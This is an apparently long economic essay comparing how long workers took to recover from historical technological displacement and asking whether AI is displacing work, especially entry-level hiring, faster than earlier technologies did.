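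Regional aid is harder to evaluate because governments give it to the places that are doing worst. Britain retrained miners, supported small businesses and built infrastructure in the coalfields. For many years it also moved miners from closing pits to surviving ones, which worked only as long as other pits stayed open. Coal Transitions' *Coal Transition in the United Kingdom* finds clear evidence that regeneration created jobs, but also that the former coalfields still have too few. Beatty, Fothergill and Powell estimated in 2007 that new jobs for men in the same areas had replaced about 60 percent of the coal jobs lost since the early 1980s. Nobody knows how many of those new jobs would have appeared without the aid. Rud and colleagues describe the aid's success as limited and report that former mining communities are still among the poorest in the country.

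### How long recovery took

Long-serving workers displaced in mass layoffs usually had not recovered by the time researchers stopped tracking them. Twenty years later, American men displaced in recessions still earned 15 to 20 percent less than expected. Those displaced during the expansion of the late 1980s did better, but their losses still took about fifteen years to fade. British miners had not recovered after fifteen years, even if they had returned to work quickly. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) found that workers who left firms that were not shrinking recovered much faster, within three to five years, though many of them had probably chosen to leave.

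In places that competed with Chinese imports, the number of jobs took ten to nineteen years to recover, but the share of residents in work had still not recovered after nineteen years. American coal districts had not recovered after more than 25 years, and the British coalfields were still short of jobs more than two decades after the closures began. Most former British miners have now reached retirement age.

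## Why did some adjustments take ten years and others fifty?

The table shows how long each adjustment took. A dash means no usable estimate exists, and "weak" marks an estimate based on inference or incomplete records. Chinese imports and the British mine closures were not labor-displacing technologies, but some of the best data on recovery comes from them.

| Episode | Adoption time | Worker recovery | Local recovery or wage catch-up | Main condition |
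|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning, Britain, 1764–1790 | 25 years | A few years for some, until larger machines displaced them (weak) | – | Shortened: the cotton trade was growing nearby |
| Wool spinning, Britain, 1790–1830s | 20–40 years | Probably never (weak) | More than 40 years | Prolonged: most villages had no other industry |
| Cotton handloom weaving, Britain, 1803–1840s | 30 years | Never for those who stayed; unknown for those who left | – | Prolonged: people kept entering the trade |
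| Threshing, Britain, 1786–1850 | 30 years in the north, at least 55 in the south | – | 20–35 years (weak) | Prolonged: the south had too many laborers until people left |
| All British wages, 1770–1900 | – | – | 60 years to more than a century (disputed) | Prolonged: output per worker grew slowly and the population quickly |
| Bootmaking, England, 1858–1911 | Less than 50 years (weak) | Few displaced; pay unknown | – | Shortened: young men stopped joining |
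| Shoemaking, United States, 1861–1900 | – | More than 10 years (weak) | – | Prolonged: railroads spread the competition quickly |
| Telephone operators, United States, 1890s–1978 | More than 40 years nationally, one night in most cities | Several years or more for many; no end date | No measurable fall in young women's employment | Shortened for entrants: other employers wanted young women |
| Tractors, United States, 1900s–1950s | 30 years | – | – | Shortened: industry and war drew people off farms |
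| Cotton pickers, United States, 1948–1972 | At most 16 years | – | More than 50 years (weak) | Prolonged: blue-collar work was soon declining elsewhere |
| Chinese imports, United States, 2000–2019 | – | More than 19 years | 10–19 years for jobs, longer for the share of residents in work | Prolonged: the new jobs went to other people |
| Mine closures, Britain, 1980s–1990s | – | More than 15 years | More than 20 years | Prolonged: few other jobs nearby |

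Some of the difference comes from who or what researchers measured. The shorter durations mostly describe young people or total jobs in a place, while the longest describe people who already did the work that the technology displaced, or villages that had lost a main source of income.

How long a technology took to spread explains little by itself. Power looms and tractors each took over most of the work in about thirty years, but hand weavers' pay never recovered, while farm wages doubled in the 1940s, soon after tractors had taken over. Four other things seem to have mattered: how much of the job loss could happen through retirement, whether workers could use their skills elsewhere, how much more customers bought as prices fell, and whether other employers were hiring.

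### Speed against attrition

Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people with 40-year careers and evenly spread ages, so that 2,500 retire each year. A machine will eventually eliminate 80,000 of the jobs. If this takes 32 years and nobody new joins, retirement covers the entire loss and employers need not dismiss anyone. If it takes eight years, only 20,000 people retire in that time and 60,000 are displaced. As long as the result is above zero,

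$$\text{workers displaced} = J - \frac{N}{C}\,T$$

where $J$ is the number of jobs lost, $N$ the number of workers at the start, $C$ the length of a career and $T$ the number of years the change takes.

The result depends heavily on nobody entering the trade. If 1,250 young people entered each year, half as many as retired, 40,000 would have joined after 32 years, and the same number of people would have to leave before retirement. Hand weaving kept attracting newcomers, while artisan bootmaking did not. Vipond's thesis concludes that when adoption is slow, the problem becomes creating opportunities for young people rather than retraining displaced workers.

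The example also assumes that jobs disappear at a steady pace. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, which *Too fast to adjust* models with a standard S-shaped curve. If the 80,000 jobs disappeared along that curve, and adoption took 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, about 6,000 jobs would disappear in the worst year, more than twice the number of retirements. For losses in the worst year to stay below 2,500, adoption would have to take about 35 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. An occupation can therefore have many dismissals even if its average rate of decline is slow enough for retirements to cover.

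People also leave jobs for reasons other than retirement, as telephone operators did in large numbers. But a high turnover rate can overstate how quickly a workforce will shrink, because recent recruits are usually the most likely to leave, and the remaining workers are increasingly people who meant to stay. Workers also quit less often when they have no other job to go to.

The speed of a transition also affects what happens to workers after they are displaced. In *Too fast to adjust*, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati models two transitions that displace the same number of people, one lasting 14.6 years and the other 4.4. He set retraining capacity to match the largest number of people displaced per year in the slower transition. In the faster one, the queue for retraining is longer, and those who finish enter their new occupations around the same time, which lowers pay there. The share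 of displaced workers in the model who leave the labor force permanently, to retire or live on disability benefits, is 8 percent in the slower transition and 26 percent in the faster one.

Each additional displaced worker also lengthens the queue for everyone else. In the model, this cost to others is 1.29 years of average earnings at the peak of the slower transition. Five years later it has fallen to 0.46 years, partly because the calculation gives less weight to later losses.

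These results come from a model, not measurements of a past transition. Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to produce the 8 percent, so only the increase to 26 percent is a finding, and it would be smaller if governments and employers could add training places quickly. But he held the number of displaced workers fixed, although a slower transition would displace fewer people because more workers would retire first.

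### Skill specificity

Displaced workers recover faster if growing occupations need skills they already have. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) tests a version of this idea with American census records. It compares manufacturing innovations after 1900, such as electricity and assembly lines, with the spread of computers and communications technology after 1980.

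The study first measured how much each technology was likely to raise demand for each occupation. For the earlier period, it used the share of an occupation's workers in manufacturing, which was high for machinists and toolmakers. For the later period, it used how much the industries employing the occupation's workers spent on computing and communications, which was high for scientists and managers.

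After 1900, employment in the favored occupations grew quickly, and older men moved into them almost as readily as younger men. The response among men under 30 was only 21 percent larger than among men aged 30 to 64. After 1980, pay in the favored occupations rose within ten years, but employment there did not grow faster than elsewhere until after 2000. Nearly all of the eventual growth came from younger men, whose response was 124 percent larger than older men's.

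Employers were already paying more for these workers in the 1980s, but it took about twenty years for enough people to move into the work. The early rise in pay helps rule out the simpler explanation that computers just spread slowly, because demand for these workers and their pay would then have grown slowly too.

Adão and colleagues argue that few incumbents had the right skills. They measured how different two occupations were by comparing how much of each consisted of manual, routine and cognitive tasks:

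$$D_{o,o'} = \sum_{v} x_{o,v}\,\log\frac{x_{o,v}}{x_{o',v}}$$

Here $x_{o,v}$ is the intensity of task type $v$ in occupation $o$. For example, a job that is 20 percent manual, 30 percent routine and 50 percent cognitive is about 0.27 from one that is 50, 30 and 20 percent, but only about 0.01 from one that is 25, 30 and 45 percent. By this measure, the occupations that benefited from computers were further from the rest of the economy than those that had benefited from manufacturing innovations. A later summary, *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2025), gives the example of a craftsman who could adapt his skills to the new industrial machines. But programming had little in common with most jobs in 1980.

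In their model, this difference can delay adjustment by decades. Existing workers keep their skills, while each new generation chooses what to learn based on the pay it expects. If existing workers can easily do the new work, they move into it at once and its pay hardly rises. If they can't, its pay stays high and attracts young people, but each year's entrants are only a small part of the workforce. The model roughly reproduces both episodes with a change only in how readily existing workers switch.

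Caution is warranted because the data cover only men, and Adão and colleagues had to apply late-twentieth-century task descriptions to occupations in 1900. The estimated link between computer exposure and task distance is also imprecise, and the two periods differed in many other ways. The most obvious alternative explanation, that changing jobs was easier in 1900, seems unlikely because many men had to leave the countryside for a city and had less insurance if the move went badly. In German data, older and younger workers in similarly exposed occupations used computers about equally, which is evidence against another explanation, that computers directly favored the young.

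The study tracks the growth of occupations, not what happened to displaced workers. The evidence from Pennsylvania is more direct. Displaced workers there who found jobs in their old industry lost less than half as much pay as those who left manufacturing. But skill specificity does not explain every long adjustment. Hand weavers stayed poor mainly because the mills had few jobs for them, rather than because they were unable to learn the work.

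### Elasticity of demand

Employment in several American industries rose for decades and then fell, though productivity grew throughout. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) explained this pattern by changes in the elasticity of demand (how strongly sales respond to a fall in price).

Suppose output per worker is multiplied by $A$ and the price falls in step, to $1/A$ of what it was. With an elasticity of demand of $\varepsilon$, sales are multiplied by $A^{\varepsilon}$. Each worker now makes $A$ times as much, so

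$$\frac{\text{employment after}}{\text{employment before}} = \frac{A^{\varepsilon}}{A} = A^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If productivity doubles, employment rises by about 41% when the price elasticity of demand is 1.5 and falls by about 29% when it is 0.5.

Bessen argues that the price elasticity of demand usually falls as a product gets cheaper. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most, such as a first set of clothes. As the price falls, they buy more clothes and then curtains. Eventually they have cloth for nearly every use, and further price cuts increase sales very little. He estimates that the elasticity for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

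During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles grew almost thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. The broadwoven textile industry still had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958, but by 2011 it had 16,000. Imports caused some of the later losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

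If the elasticity is above one, faster technological progress makes employment grow faster, the opposite of what the retirement example would suggest. But once a machine can do all of the work, higher sales no longer create jobs in the old occupation. Bessen thinks such complete automation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Disappearance is a demanding test, though, because an occupation can lose most of its workers and still exist. Artisan bootmaking in England lost about two-thirds of its jobs and still had tens of thousands of workers.

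Elasticity explains the size of an industry better than it explains what happened to the industry's workers. Hand weavers, for example, gained almost nothing from the growing demand for cotton cloth in the 1820s, because power looms met nearly all of it.

Bessen calls his elasticities very rough. His model closely fits the consumption of all three products, but a smooth curve will often fit a long, steady trend even if the theory behind it is wrong. Incomes were also rising as prices fell, and people were finding new uses for steel and cars. All three products became enormously popular, so they may overstate how much demand usually responds to falling prices. In another article, *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen concludes that new technologies may shrink some industries while others grow, and that workers may have to make disruptive moves between them.

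### New tasks and other employers

Such moves are possible only if other employers are hiring. Some of the jobs these employers offer did not exist when the displaced workers were young. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, measured this new work with the index that American census staff use to classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. When a description does not fit any existing title and appears often enough, staff add a new one. They added "airplane designer" by 1950, "mental-health counselor" by 1970 and "wind turbine technician" by 2010.

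About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. These are estimates, because the bureau does not count how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assume that if 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, 40 percent of its workers hold one of them. Many new titles describe older work that has become more common or more specialized. The bureau added "sommelier" only in 2010, but restaurants had employed sommeliers long before.

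The rest of the study suggests that new work does not always appear when machines destroy old work, although people sometimes take the 60 percent figure as reassurance that it does. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of each occupation. If a patent resembled what an occupation produces, they counted it as *augmentation*, an invention that makes the workers' output better or more varied. They counted a patent for strengthening fingernails as augmentation, for example, because it gave manicurists a new service to sell. If a patent resembled the tasks that workers perform, as an automatic mail-processing machine did, they counted it as *automation*.

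Occupations exposed to more augmentation gained new titles and workers, while those exposed to more automation lost workers and did not gain new titles. To test whether the inventions caused these changes, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier as an instrument for later ones. By this method, 10 percent more augmentation raised an occupation's employment growth by about 0.4 percentage points per decade, and 10 percent more automation lowered it by about the same amount.

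The number of new job titles also depended on demand. After 1990, occupations more exposed to Chinese imports gained fewer new titles, though the same occupations had shown no clear shortfall in the 1970s and 1980s, before the imports arrived. Occupations that benefited from population changes, including nursing and restaurant work, gained new titles faster. The workers who most need new kinds of work may be in occupations where little of it is appearing. This could partly explain why places exposed to Chinese imports recovered slowly, although Autor and colleagues compared occupations, not places.

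The kind of new work also matters. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since 1980, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid services. A factory worker displaced in 1955 therefore had a better chance of finding new work at similar pay than one displaced in 1995.

How soon new work appears after a technology arrives is less certain. *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, by Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang of the AI company micro1, argues that job losses come first. Using Autor and colleagues' data, it shows that job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of American work in 1990, while titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent in 2000. That would put the surge more than two decades after the first mass-market personal computers. The paper also cites an earlier count by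 the economist Jeffrey Lin, in which the share fell from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000. The two counts use different lists of titles and show opposite trends in the share of new work.

Esposito and Zhang also found that by 1998, firms that had first hired workers in 1978 or later had 42 percent of all employees, while firms already operating before 1978 had lost 5.7 million jobs. New firms would replace many old ones over any twenty years, so these figures don't show that computers were responsible. A comparison of industries is more informative. By 1982, established firms in industries more exposed to automation patents had clearly lost jobs relative to those in less exposed industries, and newer firms had not replaced those jobs. By 1998, newer firms seemed to have replaced more than half of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

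Displaced workers can find jobs in existing occupations if those occupations are growing, as factory work was when Americans left farms during the Second World War. Creating enough of these jobs can require a lot of investment, which is why Allen thought scarce capital had held down British wages. The jobs also have to be nearby, as they were for threshers who lived close to manufacturing centers. Otherwise workers have to move, which few people in American factory towns did after 2000.

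Employers also have to be willing to hire the people who lost their jobs. Schneider and Vipond conclude from several historical studies that age, sex, education and location all affected who could get the new jobs. A count of vacancies would therefore have overstated the prospects of hand weavers or older telephone operators.

### Can so few cases support this list?

This explanation is circular, because the four conditions come largely from the same dozen episodes they are meant to explain. If each condition is either present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only nine cases of a particular machine replacing particular workers, and most of the combinations never occurred.

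The conditions also tend to occur together. English bootmakers faced slow adoption, rising sales and a growing economy in which young men could find other work. Any of these might have been enough to protect them. Wool spinners had none of those advantages, and demand for farm labor was falling in many of their villages, so they would probably have struggled even if one condition had been better.

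No single condition guaranteed recovery. Threshing machines spread through southern England over more than half a century, but laborers still had too little winter work. Demand for cotton cloth was highly elastic, but hand weavers were still ruined. Farm laborers in the southern United States could do many kinds of manual work, but those who left in the 1960s often arrived in cities that were losing manual jobs. Even men who lost their jobs when unemployment was low usually took more than a decade to recover their earnings.

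Comparisons within an episode are more convincing than comparisons between episodes because fewer other conditions differ. Comparing cotton spinners with wool spinners, or threshers near manufacturing centers with those far from them, supports the view that other work nearby shortened the adjustment, but neither comparison measures by how many years.

Another problem is that historians have tended to choose cases that caused riots, prompted official inquiries or left unusually good records. People who moved quietly into better jobs had little reason to petition Parliament. If such transitions were common, the table makes adjustment look slower than it usually was.

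The shift from sail to steam was a large change that is rarely discussed in this context. Schneider and Vipond cite research by the economist Aimee Chin and colleagues, who found that steamships employed fewer skilled seamen and sailmakers but created demand for engineers, and that average pay was 40 percent higher than on sailing ships. That average doesn't show how the sailmakers fared, so the transition may have been less benign than it looks.

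The choice of which cases to study can also hide harm. In *Stranded spinsters*, Humphries and Schneider point out that writers on automation often discuss weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators while ignoring hand spinners, a larger group. Workers in other neglected cases may have fared as badly. Schneider writes in *Past & Present* that he and Jonathan Jayes have since found further examples of job-replacing technology, some of which led to long-term unemployment.

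Schneider also warns that hand spinning was unusual. It employed a large share of the British workforce, and productivity in spinning rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. He is right that few later machines have had a similar effect. The case is therefore better evidence of how bad an adjustment can be than of how long a typical one takes.

One remedy is to start with a complete list of occupations instead of famous cases. Autor and colleagues did this and also used an instrumental variable, which together make their evidence on new tasks the best causal evidence for any of the four conditions. But they measured job titles, employment and total pay, which don't show how many years a displaced worker needed to recover.

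The evidence on hiring elsewhere bears more directly on that question, especially the lasting earnings gap between American men displaced in recessions and those displaced in expansions. Recessions and expansions differ in ways other than hiring, but individual workers don't cause them, so the gap is unlikely to come mainly from the workers themselves. Similarly, young women's employment fell after telephone cutovers only where the Depression was most severe.

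The case for skill specificity is plausible and fits what happened to displaced workers in Pennsylvania, but it rests on comparing occupations in two periods, and a third or fourth transition could change the conclusion. Bessen's formula for demand follows from its assumptions, but his elasticities come from national trends in three industries, without a comparison group to separate the effect of lower prices from other changes.

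When a technology spreads more slowly, more workers can certainly retire before it replaces them, and telephone cutovers provide good causal evidence that sudden replacement harmed existing operators. It is harder to establish whether a slower change would have spared those same operators, because nobody has yet used the same measures to follow similar workers who faced the same machine at different speeds.

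## Is AI displacing work faster than earlier technologies did?

AI has spread through American workplaces several times faster than tractors spread across farms or electric motors through factories, but so far it has displaced few people who already had jobs. The clearest sign of displacement is that employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work such as programming and customer service. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to that decline.

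### Why electricity took forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to supply half of it, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

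A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Many early buyers of electric motors replaced the engine but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger savings came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this new layout required a new building, and an owner whose old one was still sound had good reason to wait. Similarly, AT&T took a long time to replace its operators because it had to change much else in its business first.

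In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured a different delay, from a technology's invention to its first use in each country. They estimated an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries, with shorter lags for newer technologies. For AI this lag has nearly vanished, because people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. But early arrival doesn't guarantee heavy use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), by Comin and Martí Mestieri, found that poor countries were getting new technologies sooner than before but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

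### How far AI has spread

A Census Bureau survey cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) found that 25.0 percent of American workplaces used AI in late 2026. The table compares this with earlier technologies and lists the share of users separately from the share of the work.

| Technology | Counted from | Share of users | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms, Britain | 1803 | – | 10% after 17 years, 55% after 29 |
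| Electric motors, US factories | 1882 | – | Under 5% after 17 years, about 50% after 38 |
| Tractors, US farms | 1900s | 23% after about 35 years | 40% after about 25 years |
| Dial telephones, AT&T | 1919 | – | 32% after 11 years, 60% after 21 |
| AI, US workplaces | 2022 | 25% after 4 years | Unknown |

Counting from GPT-2 in 2019 instead of ChatGPT in 2022 would nearly double AI's adoption time to almost eight years, still far less than tractors took to reach a similar share of farms. AI spread faster partly because it runs on computers and internet connections that most businesses already had.

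The share of workplaces using a technology is a poor measure of how much work is done with it. Large farms bought tractors first, so the share of farms with tractors understated how much farm work was done with them. Surveys of AI use probably overstate how much work is done with AI. The Census Bureau asks about use "in any business function", so a dental office that drafts its reminders with a chatbot counts as a user. Use also varies greatly by industry and exceeds 60 percent in computing and publishing.

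Figures for individuals also mix light and heavy use. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46 percent of American respondents used language models at work by mid-2025. Daily use is probably less common, except in some professions. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 percent had a shrinking one. AI had sped up one stage of their work and left more waiting at the next. Factories similarly gained little from a new motor when they kept their old shafts.

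Redesigned work is the hardest to measure. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some organized way. Many workers had new tasks, such as checking AI output or fitting it into other systems. These findings show some reorganization, but not how much of the old work had gone.

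AI can do much more than most businesses use it for. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It has therefore already taken over one task, coding, at a few employers, by the definition of adoption time used for looms and tractors. In research, an OpenAI model has disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

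### Fewer jobs for beginners

The most detailed evidence of displacement comes from the payroll company ADP. In a revised version of their study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do and divided them into five groups.

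Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. The shortfall, compared with keeping pace, is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

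Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. Artisan bootmaking also shrank through a lack of recruits, but that was because young men chose not to enter the trade, whereas here the choice seems to have been the employers'.

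Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to test whether the way people use AI mattered. In some occupations people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, while in others they mostly use it to help with their own work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percent lower in occupations where handing over whole tasks was one standard deviation more common. There was no such link for using Claude as a helper. This difference is the best reason to suspect AI, because a general slowdown in hiring would not obviously follow it. It is still a correlation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present any of their results as estimates of what AI caused.

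### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, think the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, roughly six months after ChatGPT's release, and they argue that few companies could have reorganized around a chatbot by then (Economic Innovation Group, *Looking for the Ladder*). They blame the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026).

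The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be ones where AI can do little of the work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers, relative to the least exposed, stayed close to 18 percentage points. That test is weaker than it looks, because they measured sensitivity from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods. Stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening for years after rates peaked.

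The critics were at least partly right about the timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledged that the decline became significant only in 2024 once they allowed for overall changes in each firm's employment. Something other than AI probably caused much of the fall in 2022 and 2023.

Over-hiring during the pandemic could also explain part of the decline, but only part. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise, so over-hiring doesn't explain the remaining 17. The pattern also holds when technology firms, which hired especially freely in those years, are excluded.

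Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated decline from 18 points to 9. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt them in exposed occupations whether or not AI existed. Or AI may be best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

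The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points among ADP's clients but only 2 points, within the margin of error, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than unexposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this difference. Some young people may also have found office work in hospitals and schools when companies stopped hiring them, which would make the national loss smaller than ADP's figures suggest.

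### Studies that find little effect

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their Danish surveys to official records of pay and hours. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, according to Marginal Revolution's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They estimated the effects of chatbots by comparing changes over time and using differences in employers' chatbot policies. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for early-career jobs.

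This evidence shows more reliably than the American payroll study how chatbots affected the workers and employers that adopted them. But it covers an earlier period, before agents could do long tasks alone, and a method that compares employers would miss a fall in hiring that affected all of them equally. In a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard liken their result to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David studied electric motors to explain the same puzzle.

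*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also finds no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, based on the government's monthly household survey. Nor did their unemployment rate rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. The survey reaches few recent graduates each month, so it could have missed a modest rise. It also counts graduates who take café jobs as employed.

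*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings had risen in occupations more exposed to language models, with little effect on unemployment. But average earnings can rise without anyone getting a raise if firms stop hiring beginners at the bottom of the pay scale.

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) compares five possible causes of young workers' worsening outcomes between April 2023 and December 2025. It attributes the largest share to a general fall in job openings and a smaller but meaningful share to changes in demand for AI-related jobs. This split may understate AI's role, because employers that expect AI to do the work also post fewer openings.

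### Layoffs and missing jobs

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs announced from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than a million layoffs of all kinds in an ordinary month.

When announcing layoffs, a company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while one that fears public anger may not mention AI. The monthly figures suggest that these announcements are a poor gauge of what the technology is doing. According to the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October, a thirtyfold drop that is too fast to reflect a change in how useful AI is.

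Some companies may also be cutting staff to pay for AI equipment. Andy Challenger of the same firm said in April that "the money for those roles" was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs. Workers dismissed for that reason lose their jobs because of AI, even though it has not taken over their work.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI. Three percent of the roughly 160 million employed Americans would be nearly 5 million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count of lost jobs. Workers can be wrong about why they lost a job, and companies can hide the reason, so the true number could be almost anywhere between the two.

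Goldman's economists see AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that by late October they thought the effect had reached finance, telecommunications and administrative services. For experienced workers who lose their jobs, the early signs resemble those from factory closures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that people aged 35 and older are suffering most and finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

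The largest estimate of lost work comes from *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US. It estimates that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (roughly 4.5 percent) fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. Irwin and Brown think most of the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which agrees with the payroll evidence. They also warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

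The estimate of that shortfall assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing as it had before 2019, which was not guaranteed. But white-collar employment has also fallen in absolute terms, by about 700,000 since April 2023, according to the same report, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings meant for beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries where AI is widespread, though it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

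### Why low unemployment settles little

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is low by historical standards, so mass displacement of people already in work is very unlikely to have happened so far. The rate is much weaker evidence about people trying to start a career.

The American labor force has about 170 million people, so if each of the 1.5 million missing jobs had left one person searching for work, the unemployment rate would be about 0.9 percentage points higher. But someone who would have become a junior analyst can wait tables, go to graduate school or give up looking, and none of these adds to unemployment. The loss of telephone operator jobs likewise had no measurable effect on young women's overall employment.

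Employment rates capture some joblessness that unemployment rates miss. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* reports that the share of new graduates with a job has fallen by 3.2 percentage points since April 2023, and attributes this to a labor market in which employers hire and dismiss few people. Such a market is hard on beginners, whatever caused it. Employment rates don't show whether graduates have the kind of job they trained for.

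### The pace so far

Between late 2022 and mid-2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell by about 3 percent a year. Artisan bootmaking in England shrank by about 2 percent a year, and British handloom weaving by about 9 percent a year once its decline began. The recent decline, AI's most visible effect, is therefore not unusually steep, and it covers only one age group. The broader measure of how fast Americans' occupations are changing has risen since 2019, but the pandemic makes it hard to attribute the rise to AI.

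The decline started unusually early. The number of cotton hand weavers kept growing for at least 17 years after power looms became practical, and the number of telephone operators kept growing for more than 30 years after the first automatic exchanges opened. If AI caused even half of the shortfall in young workers' employment, it began reducing employment much sooner after its commercial launch than either of those machines did. Some of this difference is due to better records, since payroll data can show a drop in the number of employed 24-year-old programmers within months, while historians of bootmaking had to rely on a census taken every ten years.

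## Would the conditions that ended earlier transitions hold for AI?

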